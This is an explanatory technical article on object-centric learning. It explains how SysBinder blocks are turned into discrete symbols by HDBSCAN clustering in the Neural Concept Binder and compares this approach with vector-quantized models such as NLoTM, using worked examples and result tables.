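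They compared the estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. As a baseline, they compared delta directions for different attributes. SLATE+ in the table is their improved version of SLATE. Slot Diffusion and CODA use decoders that generate an image by gradually removing noise.

| Dataset | Slot model | Same change | Different attributes |
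|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | Slot attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Easy | SLATE+ | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| CLEVR-Hard | Slot attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| CLEVR-Hard | SLATE+ | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex | SLATE+ | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex | Slot Diffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| MOVi-C | CODA | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The same change always gives the higher similarity, but the similarities are well below the 1 that exact addition would produce. If the two estimates share one part and otherwise differ at random, a similarity of 0.66 means that the shared part makes up about two thirds of their squared length. On MOVi-C, which places objects on natural backgrounds, it would make up less than a quarter. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the low figure to slots that cover too much or too little of an object, which violates the theorem's assumption of correct slots.

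They also added delta directions to the slots of other objects and decoded the results. In their examples, the intended attribute changed predictably. The main directions of change within an attribute were often meaningful. For colour in CLEVR-Hard, the first direction mostly made objects lighter or darker. These results support the assumption that attributes combine by addition, but they don't test whether each attribute's values form Gaussian clusters. They also don't show that a network can find the directions without labels, because the researchers used the true attributes to make the image pairs.

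LinSlot first uses slot attention to find the objects, then extracts blocks from each slot by projecting it onto 192 learned directions. The blocks compete for these projections much as slots compete for image features. A LinSlot block can draw on any part of the slot, whereas SysBinder cuts its slots into equal segments. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for the distance between each slot and the sum of its blocks' contributions.

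On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, LinSlot had higher disentanglement and completeness than SysBinder and the other baselines, and it separated the objects better. On CLEVR-Tex, it roughly matched the best method on disentanglement and completeness. Its informativeness was lower than the best method's on CLEVR-Hard and CLEVR-Tex, but LinSlotB, a version that passes the separate blocks to the decoder as SysBinder does, closed that gap.

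LinSlotB also beat the baselines on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, although it is trained without the penalty that makes slots equal the sum of their blocks. The improvement over SysBinder may therefore come largely from the new attention step. The training schedule matters too. LinSlot normally trains the slots alone before adding the blocks. When Gandhi and colleagues trained everything together from the start, disentanglement fell from 0.97 to 0.85 and completeness from 0.73 to 0.60.

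An identifiability theorem would not predict this drop, because it describes the best possible fit to unlimited data, not what training will find. Kivva and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their work. Gandhi and colleagues do report that LinSlot's scores varied less between random seeds than the baselines' scores, and they take this as support for their analysis. Scores would vary less if the assumptions left fewer competing solutions, but a more stable training method could have the same effect.

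Even a complete proof would only show that the blocks match the factors that generated the images. In CLEVR, these factors are also attributes that people name, because people wrote the program that generates the images. The theorem can't establish whether the factors behind photographs are also attributes that people name.

### Labelling a few of the images

Labels can select the right factors directly. Tiwari and colleagues' slot model from May 2026 reserves part of each slot for each named attribute. Training reduces reconstruction error on all the images. On the labelled images, it also matches slots to the labelled objects and penalises wrong predictions. Even the smallest labelled set, 700 images or 1 per cent of the total, contains between 2,100 and 7,000 objects, and somebody has to describe each one, including its position.

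Colour needs the most labels. With 5 per cent of the images labelled, the model identified colour only 44 per cent of the time, whereas it identified size 88 per cent of the time with the smallest labelled set. With a quarter of the images labelled, the rule learner could not find the hardest rule in the test, "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube", but it succeeded with three quarters.

In August, the same researchers tried to reduce this drawback with a model called D-OCB, presented in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026). The model penalises correlations between the parts of the code reserved for different attributes, which assumes that attributes vary independently. Every few rounds of training, it also reassigns some of the code's numbers from attributes it already predicts well to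 those it predicts less well. The table shows its accuracy in per cent with either an ordinary convolutional network or DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, as the encoder. The averages cover shape, colour, size and material.

| Model | Colour, 1% labelled | Colour, 15% labelled | Average, 1% labelled | Average, 15% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May model | 22 | 79 | 66 | 89 |
| D-OCB, convolutional | 28 | 84 | 64 | 90 |
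| D-OCB, DINOv2 | 37 | 85 | 77 | 94 |

With the convolutional encoder, D-OCB is only about as good as the May model's published results, but it clearly beats the slot VAE retrained for comparison, which averaged 55 and 76 per cent. The pretrained encoder makes a larger difference when labels are scarce, but the model still gets most colours wrong with 700 labelled images.

The researchers then gave D-OCB's symbols to four rule-learning programs. With the convolutional encoder and 15 per cent of the images labelled, a differentiable logic learner applied the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent with 1 per cent labelled. The other three programs, including a decision tree, reached about 71 per cent with the same symbols. With 15 per cent labelled, the choice of rule learner mattered more than additional labels.

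### Labelling only the answer

Another approach doesn't label individual objects. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) trains a model, DeepObjectLog, using one label for each image and a program that defines how the label follows from the objects. In the main test, each image contains up to three handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The model isn't told which digits are present, where they are or how many there are.

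For each slot, the network estimates the probability that it contains an object and the probability of each possible class. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that would produce the label. Suppose that an image has two digits, each either 0 or 1, and the label is 1. If the network gives the first slot a 0.9 chance of being a 1 and the second a 0.3 chance, the probability of the label is

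0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

Training raises this number, which here pushes the first slot towards 1 and the second towards 0. Swapping the two digits would fit a single image's label equally well, but over many images with different sums, only consistent readings of the digits fit all the labels.

DeepObjectLog's main gain is on combinations of digits that it had not seen in training, where it gave the right sum for 90 per cent of images. A slot attention model trained to predict the sum directly scored 13 per cent on these images, although it scored 99 per cent on familiar combinations. A model with the same kind of logic but no slots scored 36 per cent on the new combinations. After training on at most three digits, DeepObjectLog also added four digits correctly 70 per cent of the time and five digits 44 per cent of the time.

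On the new combinations, the method identified the objects correctly only 65 per cent of the time, less often than it gave the correct answer. Some correct sums therefore came from wrong digits, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut. Somebody also has to write the program, and the method scales less well than a purely neural model because it computes exact probabilities.

How much a label reveals about the symbols depends on the task. Colamonaco and colleagues also trained DeepObjectLog on pictures of playing cards labelled with the type of poker hand. Given the rules for types of hand that were missing from its training, it recognised them 72 per cent of the time. But they point out that these labels give more information about whether two cards have the same rank than about which rank it is. A pair of kings is still a pair if the model swaps the names of kings and queens.

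## How do continuous blocks become discrete symbols?

Even if a block encodes nothing but colour, two red cubes will usually have slightly different colour blocks. The hard binder, the second part of the Neural Concept Binder, can still give both cubes the same symbol, because it compares each block with the vectors stored in its table, the retrieval corpus. *Neural Concept Binder* describes how to build it once SysBinder has finished training:

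1. Freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run a set of images through the encoder and collect the slots.
3. Discard the slots that hold no object.
4. Take one block position at a time and cluster the vectors that the remaining slots have there.
5. For each cluster, store one or more representative vectors, each paired with the cluster's symbol.

At each block position, a new object then gets the symbol of the nearest stored vector. Each position has its own part of the table, so A3 and B3 are unrelated. The table is also specific to one encoder. Retraining the encoder changes its vectors, so the table must be rebuilt.

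None of these steps uses labels. Discrete codes are hard to learn when a network has to be trained through discrete choices, and these steps avoid that. They also take little computing time. Stammer and colleagues needed about 108 GPU hours to train one SysBinder model, but only a few hours without a GPU for the clustering.

### Finding the slots that hold objects

SysBinder produces the same number of slots for every image, so some may hold only background. Stammer and colleagues built the corpus from images of single objects, mainly to make the symbols easier to inspect later. From each image they kept the slot with the highest attention value, meaning the largest share of any one image feature. They checked this rule on 2,000 images against a selection based on the objects' true outlines, and the two methods picked the same slot in 99.45 per cent of the images.

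The rule keeps one slot per image, so in an ordinary CLEVR scene it would lose every object but one. A user could instead keep each slot whose highest attention value exceeds a threshold, though Stammer and colleagues warn that a good threshold can be hard to choose. The instructions for their code, ml-research's *NeuralConceptBinder*, include advice to check whether the rule still holds on datasets other than CLEVR and CLEVR-Easy.

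Images of single objects also never show one object partly hiding another, so the blocks for a half-hidden sphere in a crowded scene may be unlike any in the corpus.

### How HDBSCAN forms the groups

Singh and colleagues used k-means to examine SysBinder's blocks, but k-means requires the user to choose the number of groups in advance. Someone who doesn't know what a block encodes is unlikely to know how many values it has. McInnes and Healy (2017) add in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* that k-means assumes each group is roughly Gaussian and assigns every point to a group, even a stray point that fits none. They call this forced assignment "partitioning" and use "clustering" to mean finding natural groups, which may leave some points unassigned.

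The Neural Concept Binder uses HDBSCAN, short for hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise. Campello, Moulavi and Sander (2013) introduced it in *Density-Based Clustering Based on Hierarchical Density Estimates*. The algorithm looks for areas where points are crowded together, separated by emptier areas:

1. It measures how crowded the data are around each point. The core distance of a point is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, counting the point itself as the first. A short core distance means a high density. At a given distance threshold, the core points are those whose core distance is no greater than the threshold, and all other points count as noise.
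2. It adjusts the distances between points. The new distance between a and b is max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}, where d is the ordinary distance. This leaves crowded points where they are and moves isolated ones away from everything else.
3. It builds a merge tree. At a very high threshold, all points form one group. As the threshold falls, links longer than the threshold break and groups split. In the opposite direction, the same tree shows which groups merge as the threshold rises.
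4. It simplifies the tree. If fewer points break away than a minimum cluster size, the algorithm treats them as points that have dropped out, and the rest of the group continues as before.
5. It selects the most stable clusters. Points that were never in a selected cluster are noise, while points that dropped out of one still count as weak members of it.

Without the second step, one stray point between two groups could join them, according to the documentation of hdbscan, the software library that Stammer and colleagues used.

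A cluster is stable if it survives over a wide range of densities. If a cluster C appears at the threshold ε_max, and a member x leaves it at the threshold ε(x), the stability is

S(C) = Σ (1/ε(x) − 1/ε_max),

with the sum taken over all members. HDBSCAN compares each cluster with the clusters it later splits into and keeps whichever choice has the higher total stability. It works upwards from the smallest clusters, which Campello and colleagues show gives the best possible total for the whole tree.

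This example applies the procedure to ten numbers: 0, 1, 2, 7, 8, 9, 30, 36, 42 and 100. Here k is 2, so a point's core distance is its distance to the nearest other point, and the minimum cluster size is 3.

| Threshold falls below | What changes |
|---|---|
| 58 | 100 drops out |
| 21 | The numbers from 0 to 9 separate from 30, 36 and 42 |
| 6 | The group of 30, 36 and 42 breaks up |
| 5 | 0, 1 and 2 separate from 7, 8 and 9 |
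| 1 | Both of these small groups break up |

The group of six numbers from 0 to 9 lasts from a threshold of 21 to one of 5. Each member contributes 1/5 − 1/21, or about 0.15, so the group's stability is 0.91. Each of its halves lasts from 5 to 1, so each member contributes 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 and each half has a stability of 2.4. Their combined stability is 4.8, which is higher than the larger group's, so HDBSCAN keeps the halves and drops the larger group. It also keeps 30, 36 and 42 as a third cluster, because they never split into smaller clusters. It labels 100 as noise because 100 dropped out before any of the three clusters formed.

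The user doesn't have to specify three clusters or choose a distance threshold, because the gaps in the data determine which clusters are stable. In this example, no single threshold would find all three groups, because any threshold large enough to keep 30, 36 and 42 together (6 or more) would also join 2 to 7.

The width of a gap can change the number of clusters. If the second group consisted of 3.2, 4.2 and 5.2 instead of 7, 8 and 9, the group of six would have a stability of about 4.8, while its two halves would have a combined stability of only 1.0. HDBSCAN would then report one cluster instead of two. Similarly, it can give purple objects one symbol or two, depending on how their blocks are spread out.

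### Choosing the settings

The two remaining settings affect the number of clusters indirectly. The first is k, which the library calls the minimum number of samples. With a higher k, the density estimate is smoother and more points count as isolated. The second is the minimum cluster size, which rules out small groups. Stammer and colleagues tried all 81 combinations of nine values from 5 to 100 for each setting, and optimised the clustering of each block separately.

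They compared the results with a validity score that needs no labels. Moulavi, Jaskowiak and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *Density-Based Clustering Validation*. For each cluster, the score uses two distances, both adjusted for density much as in HDBSCAN. The sparseness is roughly the widest gap inside the cluster, and the separation is roughly the narrowest gap between it and any other cluster. The validity of the cluster is

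V = (separation − sparseness) / max(separation, sparseness).

A cluster with a separation of 5 and a sparseness of 1 scores 0.8, and one with those distances swapped scores −0.8. The overall score is an average weighted by cluster size and lies between −1 and 1. Noise points contribute nothing but still count in the total number of points, so if every cluster scores 0.8 but a fifth of the points are noise, the overall score is 0.64. Counting noise points this way discourages settings that leave out all the difficult points.

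Searching for better HDBSCAN settings did not clearly help. Stammer and colleagues trained decision trees to predict the attributes of CLEVR objects from their symbols. With 20 labelled objects for training, the trees were 90.5 per cent accurate with HDBSCAN's default settings and 88.6 per cent accurate with the settings chosen using the validity score. Both figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations above 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They suspect that the score was a poor guide to good settings here, but still recommend a search when nothing else is known about which settings are good.

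The number of dimensions may be part of the reason. Moulavi and colleagues wanted a measure of density that depends on all the other members of a cluster, not just a single neighbour. Their formula raises the inverse of each distance to the power d, where d is the number of dimensions, then averages the results and takes the d-th root. For a CLEVR block of 128 numbers, d is 128, and the nearest neighbour dominates the average, so the measure depends almost entirely on that one neighbour. In a cluster of 1,001 points, the resulting core distance is at most about 6 per cent greater than the distance to the nearest neighbour.

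HDBSCAN can also have trouble with long vectors. According to hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can do well on data with up to about 50 or 100 dimensions, but its performance can drop significantly beyond that. The blocks have 128 numbers on CLEVR and 256 on CLEVR-Easy. SysBinder's concept memory reduces this problem by letting each block vary in at most 63 independent directions.

### Looking up a new block

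After the clustering, the hard binder needs only the stored vectors. Let z be a new block, let e₁, e₂ and so on be the stored vectors for its position, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be their symbols. The hard binder finds the nearest stored vector and returns its symbol c:

m = argminₗ d(eₗ, z) and c = vₘ.

Here d is the ordinary straight-line distance, and argmin picks the entry l for which this distance is smallest.

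The stored vectors can be prototypes, which are cluster averages, or exemplars, which are actual members of a cluster. A prototype represents a compact, round cluster well, but HDBSCAN can find clusters of any shape. The average of a ring-shaped cluster, for instance, lies in the empty middle. According to hdbscan's *API Reference*, this is why the library returns a list of exemplars for each cluster instead of a single one. Stammer and colleagues store one prototype and a set of exemplars for each symbol.

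An example with one-number blocks shows how much the exemplars can matter. Suppose symbol A has a prototype at 0 and an exemplar at 0.6, B has a prototype at 2, and C has a prototype at 5. A new block has the value 1.1.

| Stored vector | Symbol | Distance from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (prototype) | A | 1.1 |
| 0.6 (exemplar) | A | 0.5 |
| 2 (prototype) | B | 0.9 |
| 5 (prototype) | C | 3.9 |

If the table holds only prototypes, the nearest one is at 2 and the block becomes B. With the exemplar included, the nearest vector is at 0.6 and the block becomes A. The exemplar moves the boundary between A and B from 1 to 1.3, so only blocks between those points change symbol.

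A lookup can therefore assign a block to a different cluster than the original clustering did. If HDBSCAN had put a training block at 1.1 into cluster A, a table of prototypes would still label it B. Storing more exemplars reproduces the shape of a cluster more faithfully, but gives a person more entries to check.

The exemplars improved accuracy slightly. When Stammer and colleagues trained decision trees on the symbols of 20 labelled CLEVR-Easy objects, accuracy rose from 90.5 per cent with prototypes alone to 94.2 per cent with both prototypes and exemplars. On CLEVR, it rose from 87.6 to 88.6 per cent. With 2,000 labelled objects, the gain was at most half a percentage point on either dataset. Exemplars raised accuracy in every comparison, but most of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

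They also tried a voting rule, which takes the k nearest stored vectors and returns the most common symbol among them. (This k is unrelated to the one in HDBSCAN.) The symbol's share of the votes is a rough estimate of its probability. For the block at 1.1 and k = 3, the nearest vectors are 0.6, 2 and 0. Two of the three have the symbol A, so the rule returns A, with an estimated probability of 67 per cent.

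Voting can favor symbols that have more stored vectors. A block at 1.6 is 0.4 away from B's prototype and 1 away from the nearest vector stored for A. But its three nearest vectors are again 2, 0.6 and 0, so A wins the vote because it has two entries. In the experiments, voting never did better than taking the single nearest vector, and usually did very slightly worse.

### Why unfamiliar objects still get symbols

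The lookup always returns a stored symbol, even when the block resembles none of the prototypes. In the example, a block at 50 would become C, although it is 45 away from C's prototype and the corpus contained nothing like it. Similarly, if a model trained on cubes, spheres and cylinders were shown a cone, the cone's shape block would get the symbol of the nearest stored vector, with no warning passed to the program that used the symbol.

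HDBSCAN can leave points unassigned, but the hard binder loses this advantage after the clustering. In McInnes and Healy's terms, it builds its table by clustering and then uses the table to partition, so the lookup would assign a symbol even to training blocks that HDBSCAN had classed as noise.

The hdbscan library has its own method for new points, which places them in the existing tree and can label them as noise. hdbscan's *Predicting clusters for new points* gives an example with 50 points scattered at random over a dataset with six clusters. The method assigns 15 of them to clusters and labels the other 35 as noise, whereas a nearest-neighbour lookup would have assigned all 50 to clusters.

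The vote shares don't solve this problem, because they depend only on which vectors are nearest, not on how near they are. If C had three stored vectors close to 5, all three votes for a block at 50 would go to C, giving C an estimated probability of 100 per cent. A limit on the distance to the nearest vector would catch such cases, though someone would have to choose the limit, perhaps a different one for each symbol.

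Empty slots raise the same difficulty. The demonstration script in the published code returns symbols for every slot by default, so even slots that contain only background get a full set of symbols. Users have to turn on the rule that keeps only the slot with the highest attention value.

Symbols keep their meaning when the table is fixed. If HDBSCAN ran again whenever new images arrived, it might split or merge clusters, and A3 might come to stand for something else. The drawback of a fixed table is that a new colour has no symbol of its own until someone adds entries or repeats the clustering.

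### How many symbols each block gets

The clustering does not use human categories, so the number of symbols in a block need not match the number of values that people would count. In a model that Stammer and colleagues trained on CLEVR-Easy, one block mainly encoded shape. It had a symbol for each of the three shapes and a fourth whose examples had no obvious shape in common. Another block mainly encoded colour, and two of its symbols stood for purple. A program that counts purple objects has to include both, and a classifier trained on examples of only one may fail on the other. A person can merge such duplicates later.

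A block can also get the same symbol for every object, in which case the symbol carries no information. This can happen when the block's vectors form one dense area, because Stammer and colleagues allowed the hdbscan library to return a single cluster, which it does not do by default.

Over three training runs on each dataset, most blocks had no more than 20 symbols on CLEVR-Easy and 50 on CLEVR, though a few had far more. Both figures are well above the eight colours in each dataset. The total number of symbols was much higher on CLEVR, largely because those models have 16 blocks instead of 8, and it varied more from run to run.

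Stammer and colleagues examined the blocks with the most symbols. Some held no useful information, so HDBSCAN had no good groups to find. Others encoded position, which is continuous and has no natural categories. A random sample will still have a few more objects in some places than others, and with a small minimum cluster size, HDBSCAN can turn these accidental clumps into symbols. A different sample of images would probably produce different groups.

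The vocabulary is therefore less compact than the number of blocks suggests. Eight blocks with 20 symbols each allow about 26 billion combinations (20⁸), while CLEVR-Easy has only 24 combinations of shape and colour. Two red cubes may share the symbols for red and cube but differ in several others because their positions differ. Users have to work out which blocks matter for the task, either by inspecting them or by training a classifier on labelled examples.

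## Is it better to cluster after training or to train with discrete codes?

The Neural Concept Binder creates its symbols only after the encoder is trained. The main alternative is vector quantization, in which a network learns its vectors and discrete codes together. The standard example is the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), from 2017.

### How vector quantization works

A VQ-VAE has a codebook, a list of vectors that it learns during training. The encoder turns an image, or part of one, into a vector z. The network then replaces z with the nearest codebook vector, e, and passes e to the decoder. The position of e in the list, called its index, is the discrete code.

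Suppose the codebook contains (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the encoder produces (1.5, 0.5). This output is 0.71 from the first vector and 2.12 from the second, so the decoder receives the nearer one, (2, 0). With the same two vectors in its concept memory, SysBinder would blend them into (1.61, 0.39).

As with other discrete choices, a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the result the same, so the error provides no gradient for adjusting the encoder. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which calculates how the error would change if the code vector e = (2, 0) changed, then applies that gradient to the encoder's output z = (1.5, 0.5). *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the gradients flow as if the decoder had received the original vector. This approximation is likely to be poor when z is far from e.

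Wu and colleagues give the full loss as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖².

x is the image, x̂ is the reconstruction, and sg (stop-gradient) means training treats the vector in brackets as fixed. The second term moves the codebook vector towards the encoder's output. The third term, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the codebook vector, and β sets the strength of this term. In the example, the squared distance is 0.5 in both terms, but the second term adjusts (2, 0) and the third adjusts (1.5, 0.5).

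Many systems replace the second term with a running average that moves each codebook vector towards the mean of the vectors assigned to it. This resembles k-means, except that the vectors being clustered also move during training. The commitment loss pulls the vectors for slightly different reds towards a shared centre, whereas SysBinder's loss has no term that favours tight clusters.

A codebook can also end up with entries that the network never uses. This can't happen with HDBSCAN, which builds its clusters from the data points. If a codebook vector starts at (−5, −5), far from everything the encoder produces, it is never the nearest vector to any output, so it receives no updates and stays unused. When this happens to most of the entries, the codebook has collapsed, and the network has to describe every image with the few remaining codes. Wu and colleagues count how often the network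 uses each code and move rarely used ones close to a randomly chosen encoder output, a technique called random restarts.

Some recent systems prevent collapse by borrowing from clustering. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), which compresses written reasoning into discrete codes, initializes its codebook by clustering the data. Early in training, its decoder also receives the continuous vectors. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) replaces clustering with a learned codebook, which is faster. But after training, it still represents each concept by the mean of the vectors assigned to it, because the codebook entry still reflects earlier stages of training.

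### Codes for slots and codes for blocks

The simplest way to apply this to objects would be to quantize whole slots, but each combination of attributes would then need its own code. CLEVR's shapes, colours, sizes and materials would need 96 codes, compared with 15 if each attribute value had its own code. Distinguishing 20 positions as well would raise these numbers to 1,920 and 35.

Wu and colleagues tried slot codes by giving their model a single block per slot. On CLEVR-Easy, the model could not separate the objects or reconstruct the image. On 2D Sprites, a dataset of flat coloured shapes, one slot covered all the objects. Having too few codes therefore also made the model worse at separating objects, probably because it quantizes its slots after every round of slot attention.

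A codebook of whole objects can still be useful for detecting when slot attention has split one object between several slots. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with 512 object prototypes. If two slots have the same nearest prototype, the model drops one of them. It then runs slot attention again, starting from the prototypes of the remaining slots. The final slots are continuous, so they can still record details that the prototypes leave out. However, two similar objects could share a prototype, and the model might then merge them.

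The Neural Language of Thought Model (NLoTM) updates each block separately, as SysBinder does, but uses a codebook instead of a concept memory. After each round of slot attention, it quantizes every block by replacing it with the nearest of (usually) 64 codebook vectors. All objects share the codebook for a given block position, which encourages each block position to specialise in one attribute. In a model trained on CLEVR-Easy, one block controlled colour, while another mixed the object's position with its size.

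On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, NLoTM separated objects about as well as SysBinder. On the textured scenes of CLEVR-Tex, its ARI on foreground pixels was 71 per cent, compared with SysBinder's 78.

Because each scene is a sequence of codes, a second network can learn to generate new scenes. Wu and colleagues froze the first network and trained a transformer to predict each code from the preceding ones, much as a language model predicts words. A CLEVR-Hard scene with 4 slots of 16 blocks takes 64 codes, compared with 1,024 patch tokens for a dVAE. The researchers tested the generator on 2D Sprites scenes that follow a rule: exactly one object has a colour or shape that no other object shares. They checked 128 generated images from each model. With three objects on a plain background, 75 per cent of NLoTM's images followed the rule, against 76 per cent for a generator of dVAE tokens. With four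 objects on a textured background, NLoTM scored 42 per cent and the dVAE-based generator 30 per cent.

The codebook size affected these results considerably. With fewer than 32 entries per block, the model did not train properly and produced black images, although the dataset has only 12 shapes and 7 colours. A user therefore can't set the codebook size to the number of colours, and a codebook large enough to train may hold several codes for blue. With 256 entries, only 33 per cent of the generated scenes followed the rule. Wu and colleagues suspect that the generator, which they kept at the same size, was too small for so many codes.

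### Why bare indices lose similarity

A program can read a quantized block either as an index, such as 17, or as the codebook vector stored under that index. Both identify the same entry, but the distances between vectors also show which entries are similar. Suppose codes 17 and 42 both stand for blue, with vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), and code 5 stands for red, with vector (0, 1). The two blue vectors are 0.14 apart, while the vector for code 17 is 1.41 from the red one. The indices don't contain this information, so a network that reads only indices has to learn from examples that 17 and 42 mean the same colour.

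Wu and colleagues measured the effect with an odd-one-out task. Each image contains four objects, one in each quadrant, and a transformer has to find the one with a unique property. They trained the transformer on objects with 9 shapes and 4 colours, then tested it on the other 3 shapes and 3 colours. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Input to the transformer | Training steps to reach 98% on familiar objects | Accuracy on new shapes and colours |
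|---|---|---|
| NLoTM, codebook vectors | 27,000 | 99.1% |
| NLoTM, indices | 77,000 | 46.8% |
| SysBinder, continuous blocks | 27,000 | 67.6% |
| VQ-VAE on image patches, codebook vectors | 54,500 | 55.6% |
| VQ-VAE on image patches, indices | 77,000 | 24.0% |

The transformer had not learned to interpret the indices for the new colours, so it could not detect when two of them had the same meaning. When given codebook vectors instead, it could still compare the objects. Wu and colleagues suggest that the vectors did better than SysBinder's continuous blocks because a codebook gives objects of the same colour the same fixed vectors. Continuous blocks vary from object to object, so the transformer may learn to rely on accidental details of the training objects.

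The test is easier than it may sound, because the encoders had already trained on all 12 shapes and 7 colours. The last few were new only to the transformer, so we can't infer from the 99.1 per cent how NLoTM would encode a colour missing from its own training data.

In a second task, on CLEVR-Hard, the transformer had to compute a number from the shapes, colours and materials in the scene. The test objects were new combinations of familiar values. The codebook vectors scored 71 per cent, SysBinder 70 per cent and the indices 65 per cent. Using indices lowered performance much less when the transformer had already seen each value, which supports the explanation based on similarity.

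The Neural Concept Binder's symbols are also bare identifiers, so A3 is no closer to A4 than to A9. But its retrieval corpus stores vectors for each symbol, which a program could use to compare symbols.

### Predicting object properties

*Neural Concept Binder* compares the two approaches directly. Stammer and colleagues trained decision trees, one for each attribute, to predict an object's properties from its code. They varied the number of labelled objects from 2,000 down to 20 and repeated everything with three training runs of each model. Besides the Neural Concept Binder, continuous SysBinder and NLoTM, they tested three ways of making SysBinder itself discrete:

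- **Discrete afterwards:** they train SysBinder normally, then replace each block with a single vector from its concept memory.
- **Discrete gradually:** they lower the temperature of the memory's softmax by half every 50 epochs (passes through the training data).
- **Discrete from the start:** they fix the temperature at 0.0001 throughout.

The temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the weight on one memory vector. In the earlier example, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, and 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5. At 0.0001, the first vector has practically all the weight.

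The tables give the average accuracy over the attributes in per cent, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| CLEVR | 2,000 labelled objects | 200 | 50 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Concept Binder | 97.3 ± 2.7 | 96.8 ± 3.0 | 94.7 ± 4.7 | 88.6 ± 4.7 |
| SysBinder, continuous | 98.9 ± 1.2 | 97.6 ± 2.6 | 93.3 ± 4.6 | 79.1 ± 8.8 |
| SysBinder, discrete afterwards | 86.2 ± 10.4 | 81.1 ± 12.4 | 61.7 ± 8.5 | 49.8 ± 6.7 |
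| SysBinder, discrete gradually | 88.9 ± 14.8 | 83.2 ± 17.1 | 68.8 ± 17.7 | 58.6 ± 16.1 |
| SysBinder, discrete from the start | 36.5 ± 0.0 | 36.5 ± 0.0 | 36.5 ± 0.0 | 36.5 ± 0.0 |
| NLoTM | 54.1 ± 18.8 | 50.2 ± 16.3 | 43.6 ± 13.4 | 41.5 ± 12.9 |

| CLEVR-Easy | 2,000 labelled objects | 200 | 50 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Concept Binder | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 98.5 ± 1.8 | 95.9 ± 2.9 | 94.2 ± 4.1 |
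| SysBinder, continuous | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 99.2 ± 0.4 | 91.1 ± 4.2 | 64.9 ± 10.9 |
| SysBinder, discrete afterwards | 92.5 ± 5.5 | 87.9 ± 8.1 | 78.4 ± 8.7 | 62.6 ± 7.2 |
| SysBinder, discrete gradually | 95.8 ± 4.9 | 92.4 ± 7.3 | 70.6 ± 11.9 | 54.6 ± 9.6 |
| SysBinder, discrete from the start | 22.9 ± 0.0 | 22.9 ± 0.0 | 22.9 ± 0.0 | 22.9 ± 0.0 |
| NLoTM | 84.4 ± 8.5 | 73.0 ± 8.4 | 49.9 ± 5.0 | 37.1 ± 4.1 |

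With 2,000 labelled objects, the Neural Concept Binder's symbols are within two points of the continuous blocks, although an object has at most 16 symbols in place of 2,048 numbers. Little of the information about these attributes is lost. (Position isn't among them.)

With 20 labelled objects, the symbols do better than the vectors they came from. A decision tree splits the examples on a number that separates them, and many of the 2,048 numbers will do so by chance. Suppose a branch has three red and three blue objects left to separate. An irrelevant number has a 1 in 10 chance of putting all the reds on one side and all the blues on the other. About 190 of the 1,920 numbers outside the colour block would do this, compared with at most one or two of the 15 irrelevant symbols.

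The version of SysBinder that was discrete from the start learned nothing. Its score of 36.5 per cent is exactly what guessing would give on CLEVR, averaged over shape (1/3), colour (1/8), size (1/2) and material (1/2). At such a low temperature, a small change in a block almost never changes the memory's output, so the encoder receives very little gradient, and this version has no straight-through estimator to supply one.

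The clearest evidence for clustering comes from comparing the Neural Concept Binder with a version of SysBinder made discrete after training. Their encoders had nearly the same training, and the main difference is how they choose a symbol. With 20 labelled CLEVR objects, the Neural Concept Binder scores 88.6 per cent and the discrete SysBinder scores 49.8 per cent. SysBinder describes a block by a mixture of memory vectors, so the single vector with the largest weight is a poor summary. Blocks with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 would get the same code, even if one were red and the other purple. Clustering could distinguish them because it compares the whole mixtures.

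### Changing the clustering method and the training time

Stammer and colleagues also replaced HDBSCAN with k-means. With 2,000 labelled CLEVR objects, a classifier was 97.3 per cent accurate with either method. With 50 labelled objects, switching to k-means lowered accuracy from 94.7 to 87.7 per cent, and with 20, from 88.6 to 73.5 per cent. The k-means symbols therefore contain the information needed to classify the objects, but a classifier needs more labelled examples to use it.

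A likely reason is that k-means splits some values between several symbols. If each of the eight colours has one symbol, 20 random objects will include about 93 per cent of the colour symbols on average. If each colour has three equally common symbols, 20 objects will include only about 57 per cent of the 24, and the tree will have no training examples for the rest. With 2,000 objects, every symbol appears many times.

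The choice of algorithm mattered much more than the settings of HDBSCAN, where tuning brought no clear gain over the defaults.

After only 50 epochs of encoder training, about a tenth of the usual number, the symbols gave 95.2 per cent accuracy with 2,000 labelled objects and 83.5 per cent with 20. Both figures are higher than those of any fully trained discrete version of SysBinder.

### How much the comparison can settle

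NLoTM's low scores are weaker evidence against joint training than they appear. Stammer and colleagues trained the baselines themselves, and Wu and colleagues had not tested NLoTM on the original CLEVR, whose objects are smaller than those in CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard. The standard deviation is also large, at 18.8 points, so training may have failed in some runs and worked fairly well in others. For example, two runs at 41 per cent and one at 81 would give about the same average and deviation.

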